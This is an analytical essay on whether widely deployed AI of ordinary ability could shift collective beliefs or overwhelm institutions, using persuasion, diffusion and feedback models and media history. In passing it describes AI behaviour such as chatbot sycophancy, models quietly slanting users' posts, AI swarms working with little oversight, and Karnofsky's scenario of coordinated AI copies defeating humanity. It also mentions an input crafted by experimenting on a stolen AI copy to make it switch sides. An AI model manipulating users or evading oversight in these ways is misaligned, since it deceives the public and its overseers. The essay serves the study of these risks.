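# Whether AI of ordinary ability can cause large societal disruption

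## The claim and the terms it needs

Many accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence concern systems far more able than people. A separate line of argument concerns systems of middling ability that run in very large numbers. Suppose, for example, that a brilliant persuader talks to twenty people a day and wins over half of them. She changes ten minds a day. A million copies of a mediocre chatbot, each talking to twenty people a day and winning over one in 200, would change 100,000. These figures are invented, and most of the dispute is about what they leave out: whether anyone would agree to talk to the chatbot, whether the changed minds would stay changed, and whether a rival's million chatbots would change them back.

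The claim is that AI no better than an ordinary person could still shift collective beliefs and damage institutions if it were deployed widely enough. Ordinary-capability AI means a system that does the task in question no better than a competent non-expert, whatever it can do elsewhere. The same model can be ordinary at writing to a regulator and outstanding at mathematics. Superhuman capability means performing a single instance of a task better than the best human experts. Some systems fall between the two and work about as well as a good professional. Their results need care because they fit neither label. Scale refers to speed, low cost and the number of copies, and is separate from capability.

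Large societal disruption covers three kinds of outcome. One is a lasting shift in what a population believes or does, as when a country's vaccination rate drops and stays down. Another is an institution that can no longer do its job under its old rules, such as a court with more filings than its clerks can read. The third is political violence or breakdown. The harm taxonomy in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) similarly separates societal destabilization from the erosion of trust in public institutions, but it counts strikes and demonstrations as destabilization. These are routine in democracies, so they aren't enough to count as breakdown here. "Lasting" has no exact threshold, though a change of opinion that fades within a week clearly doesn't qualify.

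### Six premises

An information channel is any route by which people or institutions receive information, such as a feed, a search engine, a chatbot, a newspaper, a public consultation, a court registry or a scientific journal. Six conditions must hold for AI of ordinary ability to cause a large disruption through such a channel.

1. The output is good enough for the channel.
2. It is cheap enough to scale.
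3. The channel admits it.
4. People or institutions respond to it at least slightly.
5. Small responses add up instead of cancelling.
6. Defences do not adapt in time.

Blind comparisons of human and machine text provide evidence about the quality of machine text, and so do cases in which officials accepted it without knowing its source. The security technologist Bruce Schneier describes one in *How AI Will Change Democracy* (Schneier on Security, 2024). In November 2023 the city of Porto Alegre, Brazil, enacted a water-meter law written by ChatGPT. A councilman had asked the chatbot for a bill and submitted the result without telling anyone that ChatGPT had written it, and his colleagues passed it unchanged. The law itself was not disruptive, but the episode shows that machine text may only need to look like a competent bill to become law.

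The evidence on cost comes from prices and operators' budgets. Low costs do the most damage where recipients relied on expense as a filter. Schneier on Security points out that suing someone is a strong social signal because it costs money. If the cost fell to nothing, the signal would vanish and courts would receive orders of magnitude more lawsuits. The courts would then suffer from the verification gap, the difference between the low cost of producing plausible text and the higher cost of checking it.

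Evidence on whether a channel accepts the material comes from platform records, journal submissions, court dockets and investigations of influence operations, which are coordinated and usually concealed campaigns to change what a public believes or does. Reach, the share of a population that a message or system gets to, is different from volume, because a million posts without readers have no reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of risks to civilisation, says that the consequences of synthetic content depend on audiences, distribution systems, verification practices and institutional responses, and that the quantity of such content is not a sufficient measure of harm.

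Feed algorithms are the opposite case, with little ability and enormous reach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used them as a key example in his 2021 Reith Lectures. The New Statesman (2021) quotes him as saying that they are not "particularly intelligent" and yet have more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in history. He attributes this power to their direct influence on billions of people, in a passage from his book *Human Compatible* that Murray reproduces in *Algorithms That Change Us*. Russell also makes the bolder claim that they learn to make users more extreme, because extreme users click more predictably. The algorithms' reach does not establish that causal claim.

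The usual measure of human responses is the persuasion effect, the average change in belief or behaviour that exposure causes compared with a control group, expressed in percentage points or scale points. Randomised experiments measure it most cleanly. Field studies measure it under everyday conditions, and natural experiments replace random assignment with an accident of history or geography, such as uneven radio reception. The effect can be unintended. For example, a chatbot can shift its users' views through sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and flatter them.

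The effect could plausibly be close to zero in many cases. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes a commenter called Benquo, who suggests that people without trusted filters may already ignore clever arguments and instead judge whether the speaker seems friendly, using signs of group membership that are hard to fake. Such people would be difficult to persuade of anything, so their mistaken beliefs would also be difficult to correct.

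The premise about adding up applies differently to beliefs and to institutions. If one campaign pushes voters left and another pushes them right, their effects may largely cancel. They don't cancel under correlated influence, which pushes many people in the same direction, as a single widely used chatbot with one slant might. The evidence on beliefs comes from formal models and the history of earlier media. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models an AI system that feeds information into a social network and then retrains on what the network produces. In that model, even small distortions may spread and shape aggregate beliefs, and whether they persist or grow depends on the network's structure and on verification. No such model is needed to show that workloads add up at a court or a journal, because ten thousand extra submissions take up staff time whichever side they favour.

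Evidence on defences is the hardest to get, since it has to show how people and institutions responded. The relevant quality is resilience, their ability to absorb a disruption, adapt and recover. Holden Karnofsky gives the optimistic view in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), where he says that civilisation went through world wars and dramatic changes in communication in little more than a century without seeming to come close to collapse. He regards AI-driven misinformation as a real concern, but says that if AI raised no bigger worries than that, he would probably still be working on help for people in poor countries.

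Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80% probability, and treated them as independent, would give the conclusion about 26%. But the premises are not independent, because the same progress in language models both improves quality and lowers cost. They also need to hold for only one important channel. For example, the conclusion could be true because the courts filled up with cases, even if voters could not be swayed.

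### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave an early and fairly full version of the argument in 2020, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*. He labelled it speculation. He was discussing GPT-3, and left open whether it was good enough even for automated scams. The essay is therefore a forecast, written when AI was at best weak at persuasion.

He describes six types of tool. Analyzers extend what campaigns and advertisers already do with focus groups, demographic data and tests of one message against another. Feeders are the recommendation algorithms and search engines that select what people see, and Kokotajlo thought bias in that selection was a much bigger problem than fake news. Chatbots talk to the target directly. A company might optimise one to hold the attention of millions of users, then retrain it to persuade them that a certain ideology is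 true or a certain government is good. Coaches advise a human persuader on what to say next, using the chat history and whatever else is known about the target.

One of the other two is drugs that make people more suggestible, perhaps combined with a coach. The other, which he calls the Imperius curse, is an input that gets its target to grant a request or even switch sides in a conflict. He presumes that this would fail on humans but might work on AI systems, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it until something works.

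Kokotajlo gives ten reasons, some stronger than others, why such tools would improve faster than people's defences against them before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. The central one is that persuasion does not require general intelligence. Most of the tools already existed in weak form, and nothing obvious stops them from improving gradually. Language modelling seemed to be advancing faster than the rest of AI, which would bring passable chatbots, and a chatbot not intelligent enough to be a good companion might still be a good coach. The same progress would let developers cheaply measure something like a user's ideology, and so train systems to change it.

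Several of the other reasons concern learning. Past propagandists learned from slow, noisy signals, if they learned at all, whereas an AI tool could learn constantly from a whole population. Some persuasion strategies may work only after much trial and error on a particular type of person, and no human persuader has data from millions of similar conversations. Kokotajlo also suspects an overhang, meaning that strong tools may already be possible but ethical scruples and risk have kept people from building them. If so, one success could lead better-funded groups to rush to copy it.

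He also adds a more general prior that the balance between attack and defence shifts often, as it has between weapons and armour. Print, radio and the internet may each have shifted it towards persuaders. His appeal to recent experience is the weakest of the ten. It seemed to him that collective epistemology, roughly a society's ability to work out together what is true, had deteriorated over the previous decade or so, but he offers no measurement of it.

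For AI of ordinary ability, the most important reason is that small improvements matter. Kokotajlo calls it "a big deal" if an analyzer gives a message a 10% higher replication rate, or if a coach makes requests 30% more likely to succeed. With a higher replication rate, each person who picks up the message passes it to more people, who do the same, so a gain too small to notice in one conversation can compound as the message spreads. The gain can also make no difference if the message was dying out anyway. In a later discussion, he guessed that even effects of a few percentage points would have a big impact on society.

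Kokotajlo expected ideologies to use the tools to harden their members' convictions and recruit outsiders. He predicted fewer, stronger ideologies because larger ones have more money and data. When a reader suggested that the number might stay the same while each became harder to leave, he allowed that he had perhaps been wrong to stress the number. He thought it unlikely that truth would win once every side had good argument-making software, because two decades of the internet had not produced that result.

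Even so, he expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, defences to improve too, and collective epistemology to decline on net, though not massively. The damage would mostly be indirect. A society somewhat worse at noticing and solving problems would handle AI safety worse and run a higher risk of war, revolution and sectarian conflict. This is close to what other writers call accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a shock causes a catastrophe.

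He gave a 5% chance that all this matters more than alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and added that it probably doesn't. He later said it was a mistake to use the phrase "AI takeover" in the essay's subtitle. In the same discussion, though, he defended a loose sense of the phrase, in which people use persuasion tools on themselves and become increasingly dogmatic servants of whatever worldview they fed into the tools.

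Part of this argument assumes more than ordinary ability. A tool that has learned from millions of transcripts which sequence of moves works on a given demographic has information that no human persuader has. If it performed as Kokotajlo imagined, it would be superhuman within a single conversation. The crude feeder and the passable chatbot don't require that assumption, and their strength is the number of people they reach.

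### Whether scale is already superhuman

A natural objection is that the distinction is meaningless. No person can hold a million conversations at once, so a million coordinated copies are a superhuman system, and calling them ordinary only hides this.

Schneier's work has the vocabulary for an answer. Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, credited computers with traditional advantages in speed, scale and scope. By the time of *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*, in 2023, he had added sophistication. He and Nathan Sanders explain all four in Schneier on Security's *Where AI Provides Value* (2025):

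- Speed is doing what people do well, only faster, as when software sharpens satellite images that a person could sharpen by hand.
- Scale is doing in millions of places at once what a person can do well in one. Their example is the targeting of advertisements for every product, website and internet user.
- Scope is doing more kinds of task than any one person could, even if a specialist would do each of them better.
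- Sophistication is taking more factors into account than a person can. Chess programs have it, and so does AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Superhuman capability is mainly a matter of sophistication. A system can have great speed, scale and scope even if its output is mediocre. A propaganda program that writes passable Finnish, Hausa and Tagalog has more scope than any human propagandist, but a Finnish reader sees only the passable Finnish. Schneier and Sanders write that AI can be useful when it is merely "adequate and scalable", and that with a fixed amount of computing power one generally has to trade scale for sophistication. An operator who wants scale therefore has a reason to choose a less sophisticated model.

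Much of the objection is right. Schneier on Security itself attributes the worry about AI-controlled accounts to their "superhuman scale", and adds that a change in degree can become a change in kind, as with high-speed trading, which is a different activity from human trading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses the term "collective superintelligence" for systems made up of many smaller intellects. But his strict definition, as given in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires overall performance that "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Even large companies, which AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls superintelligent only in a limited sense, do not meet this standard, and a million chatbots that can each write a plausible product review fall far short of it.

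More copies also help far more with some tasks than with others. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little faster than one. Collective intelligence is good at work that splits into independent parts. Talking to a population and sending comments to a government agency split almost perfectly, because no conversation or comment has to wait for another, while proving a theorem mostly doesn't split. The claim about ordinary ability is therefore plausible for information channels in particular, and it does not carry over to every danger people associate with AI.

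Karnofsky's post is the best-known argument that AIs could prevail through numbers rather than genius, but it differs from the claim examined here. He supposes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, and that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He argues that if the copies coordinated against humanity, they could defeat it without being cleverer than people. But each copy can do whatever a remote worker can do, and might have the skills of a highly paid scientist or engineer, which is well above ordinary ability. By defeat he means that people could be killed, enslaved or contained, and he expressly sets aside subtle manipulation and a less informed public. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply to the post, finds its conclusion plausible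 but doubts that such large numbers are critical to it.

The objection still has some force when AIs coordinate. An AI swarm consists of many AI-run personas with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt with little human oversight. If the personas pool what they learn, the swarm may accumulate better information about what persuades a town's residents than any human campaign has, and its individual messages may improve until they are no longer ordinary. This can be tested by comparing single messages, each shown to one person. If the swarm's message is no more persuasive than a competent amateur's, the swarm's advantage is scale.

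### The level of ability that a harm requires

The claim concerns the least ability that would have been enough to cause the harm, so the question is still relevant even though some AI systems of 2026 beat human experts in controlled tests, including tests of persuasion. If filings from a superhuman model overwhelm a court, and filings from a much weaker model would have done the same, then ordinary ability was enough.

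How strongly a finding supports the claim depends on the ability of the system involved. Damage done by a crude system supports it directly. A large persuasion effect from a superhuman system barely supports it, because the effect may have depended on the system's extra skill. A small effect from a superhuman system counts against the claim, at least for persuasion, because a weaker system would presumably have had no larger effect per person.

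It also affects the law. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, in the text quoted by Emergo by UL, a regulatory consultancy. The definition also mentions reach, but the working threshold is computing power. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety and security duties currently apply to providers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Providers of models between 10^23 and 10^25 have to meet only transparency and copyright requirements. Models as old as GPT-4 exceed the higher threshold, so the safety and security duties extend well beyond the newest systems. But a smaller model that writes passable letters could still fall below that threshold, even if someone ran a million copies of it.

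## Models of how small influences move a whole population

A million copies of a mediocre AI system have many small effects on people. Whether these add up to a large effect on the population depends on how people influence one another, how many of them rely on the same source, and whether the AI later learns from people it has already influenced. A fairly simple model describes each factor. The inputs in the worked examples are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

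### Reach times effect

The most basic calculation treats every voter separately:

votes changed = voters × reach × persuasion effect

Suppose a country has 100 million voters, a campaign reaches 10% of them, and exposure raises support for its candidate by 2 percentage points. Of the 10 million people reached, 200,000 vote for the candidate because of the campaign, which is 0.2% of the electorate. The gap between the candidates moves by 400,000 votes if those people would otherwise have voted for the opponent, and by 200,000 if they would have stayed at home. Either shift would decide a very close election but would not change the result of most others.

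In this model, a larger audience can make up for a smaller effect per person. A system with a tenth of the effect, 0.2 points, would change the same 200,000 votes if it reached the whole electorate. The weaker system matches the stronger one only if it can get ten times the audience.

If the other side runs its own campaign, its result has to come off:

net votes = voters × (our reach × our effect − their reach × their effect)

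If two rival campaigns each reach 10% of voters and are equally persuasive, the net result is zero, even though 400,000 people have changed their votes. If one reaches only 8%, the other gains 40,000 votes on balance. The net result depends on the difference between the campaigns, so neither gains much if both adopt the same chatbot at the same time. But if each campaign reaches only its own sympathisers and hardens their views, the two halves of the country move further apart even though the average view stays the same.

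The formula also has no time in it. If half of the effect fades before election day, the original 200,000 votes become 100,000.

### Messages that people pass on

Some messages go on spreading after the campaign has stopped paying for them. Let R be the average number of further people whom each believer convinces. If R is below 1, the total number of believers, including the first, is on average

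total = 1 / (1 − R)

At R = 0.95, the first believer convinces 0.95 people on average, they convince about 0.90 more, and so on until the message stops spreading, after reaching an average of 20 people.

Kokotajlo's example of a tool that makes messages replicate 10% better would raise R to 1.045. The sum then has no limit, but the message will probably still die, because luck matters a great deal while only a few people have heard it. If the number of people each believer convinces follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events, the probability p that the message takes off satisfies

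p = 1 − e^(−1.045p)

which gives about 8%. In the other 92% of cases it reaches 23 people on average before it dies, hardly more than it did without the tool.

A message that takes off eventually runs out of new people to convince. If everyone mixes with everyone and nobody can be convinced twice, the same equation gives the share of the population it reaches before then. That share is again about 8%, or more than 8 million people in a country of 100 million.

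| People each believer convinces | Average total reached | Average total after a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 20 | no fixed limit, with an 8% chance of taking off |

A gain in how often people share a message matters most when the message was already close to spreading by itself. Low cost may matter more than this gain, because it lets an operator launch many messages. If an operator launches 20 unrelated messages, each with an 8% chance of taking off, the chance that at least one does is about 81%. None of them has to be better than what a competent amateur would write. However, all 20 must be messages that each recipient already passes on to slightly more than one other person on average, and most messages presumably don't spread that well.

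### Thresholds for joining in

People often wait to see what others do before they act. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this by giving each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins. At each step,

number acting next = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number acting now

In a crowd of 100 people, suppose each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, and the riot would end with one participant.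 This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but an observer would think the two crowds were very different.

A fake participant could reverse the result. Suppose that people in the second crowd judge the turnout by what they see online, and that one automated account claims to be taking part. Two people now seem to be acting, so both people with threshold 2 join in. That brings the apparent total to four, and everyone else follows. The account needs very little ability, because it only has to pass as a person and doesn't have to persuade anyone that rioting is justified.

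The example depends on an unusually even spread of thresholds. If 100 people draw their thresholds at random from 0 to 99, all of them riot in only about 2.7% of draws. Most crowds have a gap in their thresholds that stops the cascade, and filling that gap often only lets the cascade continue to the next one.

### Errors that everyone shares

The cost of correlated influence can be calculated. Let s be the typical size of one person's error, n the number of people, and r the correlation between any two people's errors. Then

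variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

and the typical error of the average is the square root of that. Suppose a million people estimate something, each with a typical error of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average is off by about 0.01 point. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is off by about 1 point, a hundred times as much. The million people are then about as accurate as 100 independent ones, and adding another million barely helps.

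Few people would notice such a weak correlation in daily life. It amounts to a shared error of about 1 point within individual errors of about 10, so two neighbours who compared their estimates would still disagree about as much as usual. The formula has no term for how capable the shared source is, so a chatbot with modest abilities and a hundred million users could produce the correlation, as could a school textbook.

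If people use several chatbots whose errors are unrelated, the errors partly cancel out. Five chatbots with equal shares of the public would cut the 1-point error to about 0.45. But Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that language models from different families had largely similar slants across topics. They suggest that overlapping internet training data may be the reason. If the five chatbots have similar slants, the error would shrink by less than this calculation implies.

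Sources can also become correlated unnoticed. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a simulation study of a model that looks up documents containing its own earlier answers, gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. The list still comes from the model, but software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article. People who all rely on Google's top results produce the same kind of overlap, but AI makes it much easier to flood the internet with derivative content.

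### AI that learns from beliefs it helped to form

The film list can end up in the training data of the next model. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information, and this combination makes a feedback loop possible.

The economists Olivier Bos and Stefano Bosi model such a loop in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*. They follow the average distortion in people's beliefs, E, and the distortion in what AI produces, A. Both are distances from the truth. In simplified notation, each round goes as follows:

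new E = (1 − d) × [(1 − u) × g × E + u × (1 − f) × A]

new A = k × A + (1 − k) × E

People get a share u of their information from AI. The factor g measures how strongly conversation, resharing and ranking algorithms magnify a distortion in one round. Checking and forgetting remove a share d of the distortion, and a regulator filters out a share f of the AI's distortion before it reaches anyone. At each retraining the AI keeps a share k of its old distortion and takes the rest from society.

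Distortions fade if (1 − d) × [(1 − u) × g + u × (1 − f)] is below 1, and grow if it is above 1. With g = 1.5, d = 0.2, u = 0.3 and no filter (f = 0), the result is 1.08, so small errors grow from round to round. Filtering out a third of the AI's distortion (f = 1/3) lowers the result to exactly 1. Bos and Bosi present this minimum filter as the regulator's target and compare the threshold to the reproduction number of an epidemic.

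This society was already unstable without AI. Its figure was then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is worse than the 1.08 with AI. In these equations AI content replaces conversation, and only conversation gets magnified, so adding AI slows the growth of errors. If society's own figure, (1 − d) × g, is below 1, no amount of AI can raise the combined figure above 1, because the combined figure is a weighted average of two numbers that are both below 1. Bos and Bosi write that such a stable society needs more filtering as AI use rises. In their formula, however, the amount needed stays negative as it rises, so no filtering is required at any level of AI use. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about societies that already magnify their errors, but no mechanism by which AI would make a stable society unstable.

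The model shows how a stable society could acquire a lasting distortion. If the AI has a constant error that retraining never corrects, and g is lowered to 1.1, society's distortion settles at about 63% of the AI's and stays there for as long as the AI keeps its error. A less accurate AI distorts society more in this case, so the effect doesn't require high ability.

In a network where people talk mostly to others like themselves, distortions stay in their clusters for longer, but the long-run threshold doesn't change. When a small core of platforms and prominent accounts supplies information to everyone else, errors in the core have far more effect than errors at the edge, and a regulator with a fixed budget does better by filtering the core. The equations are an approximation that holds only for beliefs close to the truth, so they can't describe a society after distortions have grown large.

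Feedback can also mislead a population even when the AI introduces no error. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that only averages people's beliefs and reports the average back to them. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased piece of evidence, then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them and the AI's output. Everyone eventually agrees, and the learning gap is the distance between this consensus and the plain average of all the original evidence.

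Suppose a majority makes up two thirds of the population and its evidence averages 60, while the minority's averages 30. The right answer is the average across the whole population, which is 50. If people are five times as likely to have a link within their own group as across groups, the majority ends up with about 76% of the influence and the consensus is 52.8. Now suppose everyone also gives 20% of their attention to an AI that draws 90% of its training data from the majority, and each update to the AI's output is half its old output and half current beliefs. The majority's influence rises to about 82% and the consensus to 54.7. The learning gap, which is the distance between the consensus and the right answer, grows by about 70%, even though the AI only combines beliefs that people already hold.

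Different training weights can instead improve on the consensus that people would reach alone. But nobody knows exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that essentially no choice of weights helps across the whole range of plausible societies if the AI updates faster than some threshold, though such a choice exists if it updates slowly enough. Favouring the minority is also unreliable, because with modest reliance on the AI it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. Several local AIs, each trained on input from people who know a topic first-hand, improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with one global system worsens learning on at least one.

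### Knowledge collapse

In those models people keep thinking as hard as before, whereas *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens if AI gives them a reason to think less. In its model, a decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge. People who work something out for themselves learn about their own case and also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares, but they get no personal reward for adding to it. The AI gives advice on the particular case and adds nothing to general knowledge.

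General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is its precision, roughly how accurately the community understands the world, then

1 / new X = 1 / (X + new findings) + drift

where drift is the rate at which the world changes. With a drift of 0.1 and new findings of 1 per period, X settles at 2.7. If people halve their effort and new findings drop to 0.5, it settles at 2.0, about a quarter lower. The loss may not end there, because less general knowledge makes working out one's own case less useful, which reduces effort again.

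Whether this spiral eliminates general knowledge depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the marginal return to effort cuts effort by about 34%. Below 4, any positive stock of knowledge recovers to a single stable level, though more accurate AI makes that level lower. Above 4, there can be two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, and the initial stock determines which one occurs. Once the AI's advice passes a certain accuracy, the community ends up with no general knowledge regardless of how much it had at the start.

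This result counts against the claim that AI of ordinary ability can cause large disruption. More accurate advice brings the collapse of general knowledge closer, while a moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues even consider deliberately making the AI's advice less precise. Better pooling of human knowledge always helps in their model, but the AI accuracy that a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its capacity to pool knowledge. If AI can also generate some general knowledge through synthetic data, some knowledge survives even in the bad outcome.

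Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that people who stop reasoning in public make others worse off, but object that the result depends on an elasticity that the original paper doesn't estimate. They cite a fall of about a quarter in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. That fits the model, but it would also fit programmers moving the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, where outsiders can't count it. And if people put the effort they save into harder problems and share the solutions, the stock of knowledge could grow.

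Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats each generation as identical individuals who make one choice of effort, with no older generation overlapping the younger one. She argues that including an overlapping older generation would change the stability results. That is plausible, but only a worked-out model would show how much the critical elasticity moves.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) attributes the welfare loss to deterioration of the AI itself. Model collapse is the loss of diversity and accuracy in AI systems trained on the output of earlier ones. In the paper's model, good performance attracts users, who fill the culture with AI-generated work, and training on that work degrades the next system. The outcome depends on how severe the degradation is and how strong an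 incentive people have to do the task without AI.

### AI as an editor between people

The formula most closely tied to measured behaviour concerns AI that rewrites what people say to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models to turn short human-written texts on 13 contested topics into social media posts, either by drafting a post from an argument or by polishing an existing post. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. For each topic, five automatic classifiers then scored the original and edited texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias was the edited text's score minus the original's.

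In the polishing test, Gemma-3-12b-it, a fairly small open model from Google, shifted posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them against. Most other models behaved similarly, though a few pairs of model and topic showed no clear bias. The models' stated opinions were a poor guide to their edits, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion but nudged people's posts against it. Polishing a short post needs only ordinary capability, since a competent amateur can easily do it. However, classifiers scored the posts, and human readers might not perceive the same shifts.

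To see what such edits could do to a network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt a standard model in which people never quite let go of their original opinion:

new opinion = w × original opinion + (1 − w) × average of friends' opinions as edited by the AI

The weight w is stubbornness. In the simplest version the AI pulls every post a fixed fraction c of the way towards its own neutral point, like an invisible friend whom everybody has and who never changes its mind. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence balances out across the network, the average opinion shifts in the long run by

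shift = one-off bias × (1 − w) / (w + (1 − w) × c)

Suppose the average opinion is 0.5, the AI's neutral point is 0.8 and c is 0.1. Editing everyone's original opinion once would move the average a tenth of the way to the neutral point, a shift of 0.03. The long-run shift depends on how stubborn people are.

| Stubbornness w | Multiplier | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
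| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

When stubbornness is above about 0.47, the network shrinks the AI's bias. The network therefore magnifies the bias only when people give their friends' posts more weight than their own starting views.

The simulations replace these assumptions with a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users and real edits made by Gemma. In one set of runs, on abortion, 60% of users passed every post through the AI. The average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off amount. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. However, the users' opinions and stubbornness were simulated, and few people would send every post they write through an editor. If the AI's bias is very small, a shift about nine times as large may still be small.

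An audit of X suggests how easily a company could set the direction of such an influence. X has a button that asks the chatbot Grok to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran Grok's published instructions on 78 old posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and used another model to classify the 1,170 resulting claims. Grok's claims supported the post 35% of the time when it was pro-choice and more than half of the time when it was pro-life. The estimated difference was 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38). Most of it came from one line in the instructions, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", and without that line the difference was no longer statistically significant.

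### Distance from a threshold, and cancellation

Several of these models have a threshold beyond which a small push has a large effect, but none of them can be used to determine how close a real society is to one. This may not matter much for messages, because an operator can try many and only one has to be close to spreading by itself. Crowds are harder to assess. In Granovetter's example, an error of one in the number of others a single person must see rioting before joining changes the forecast from 100 rioters to one, and no survey of people's willingness to act is that precise. For knowledge collapse, Kallel and El Louadi think field data could show how fast general knowledge goes out of date and how strongly effort responds to AI, but they expect it to be harder to measure how much each person's effort adds to the common stock of knowledge.

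Societies usually seem to have some margin before they reach a tipping point. Rumours, scandals and propaganda push on them all the time, and if most were close to tipping, they would presumably do so more often. This indirect argument is weaker if AI changes the conditions, for instance by making people less stubborn or by speeding up the exchange between beliefs and training data. Past stability would then be poor evidence that the margin remains.

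The models mostly assume from the start whether opposing influences cancel out or add up. The reach formula subtracts one campaign from the other. In Bos and Bosi's equations, a distortion is a distance from the truth and can't be negative, so errors to the left and to the right add up. The editing model has only one AI, with one neutral point. If half of the users instead had an editor with a neutral point of 0.8 and the other half had one with a neutral point of 0.2, an average opinion of 0.5 would not move.

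Similar slants across model families suggest that switching brands would cancel little of their influence. On abortion, however, Gemma's edits leaned in favour while Grok's explanations leaned pro-life, so two products on the same network could push opinion in opposite directions. How much would cancel depends on who uses each product. If the slants were equal and opposite and 80% of people used one product, the net effect would be 60% of what it would be if everyone used that product.

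## Historical evidence from print, radio, television and mobile internet

Models cannot measure how close a real society is to a threshold, but historical evidence can show whether a new medium has ever helped push a society past one. Print, radio and television all changed societies, even though the machines had no intelligence and their builders neither planned nor foresaw most of the effects. In the 1450s Johannes Gutenberg's press in Mainz printed indulgences, which the Catholic Church offered to reduce punishment for sins. In 1517 Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, and printers spread his attack across Germany. The press contributed to the Reformation without Gutenberg needing to want one or be exceptionally persuasive.

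The history of media suggests by analogy that AI could disrupt a society without being brilliant and without its developers intending any harm. However, the analogy leaves out the ability of the people who wrote the messages. A press or a transmitter cannot compose a sentence, but the press spread the work of Luther, who was an exceptionally good writer. This history is therefore strong evidence that a medium can disrupt a society without being intelligent, but much weaker evidence that the messages it carries can do so without intelligent authors.

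Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the analogy in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. Cultural technologies, such as writing and print, let people use information that others have gathered. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, condense what millions of people know or want into something simple enough to act on. A price does this for buyers and sellers who never meet, and gross domestic product does it for a whole economy. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models combine features of both. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, which the model summarises and rearranges.

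Such summaries leave things out, and the omissions can do unintended damage. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building.

They class AI with print, markets and bureaucracies, and think this is a reason to expect a larger potential impact, because those technologies were central to the upheavals of the 18th and 19th centuries. They don't claim to know that large models will matter as much, and mention Wikipedia as a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited. They also deny that large models are intelligent agents or that more data and computing power will make them so. That claim was about the systems of early 2025, and the historical comparison doesn't depend on it, since a technology could disrupt a society whether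 or not it acts by itself. In a follow-up, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and his co-author Cosma Shalizi describe AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution".

The analogy only helps if the earlier media caused the changes that followed them. Printers set up in rich trading towns, and radio reached cities before villages, so places with a new medium differed from places without it in many other ways. Researchers try to address this problem with natural experiments.

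### Print

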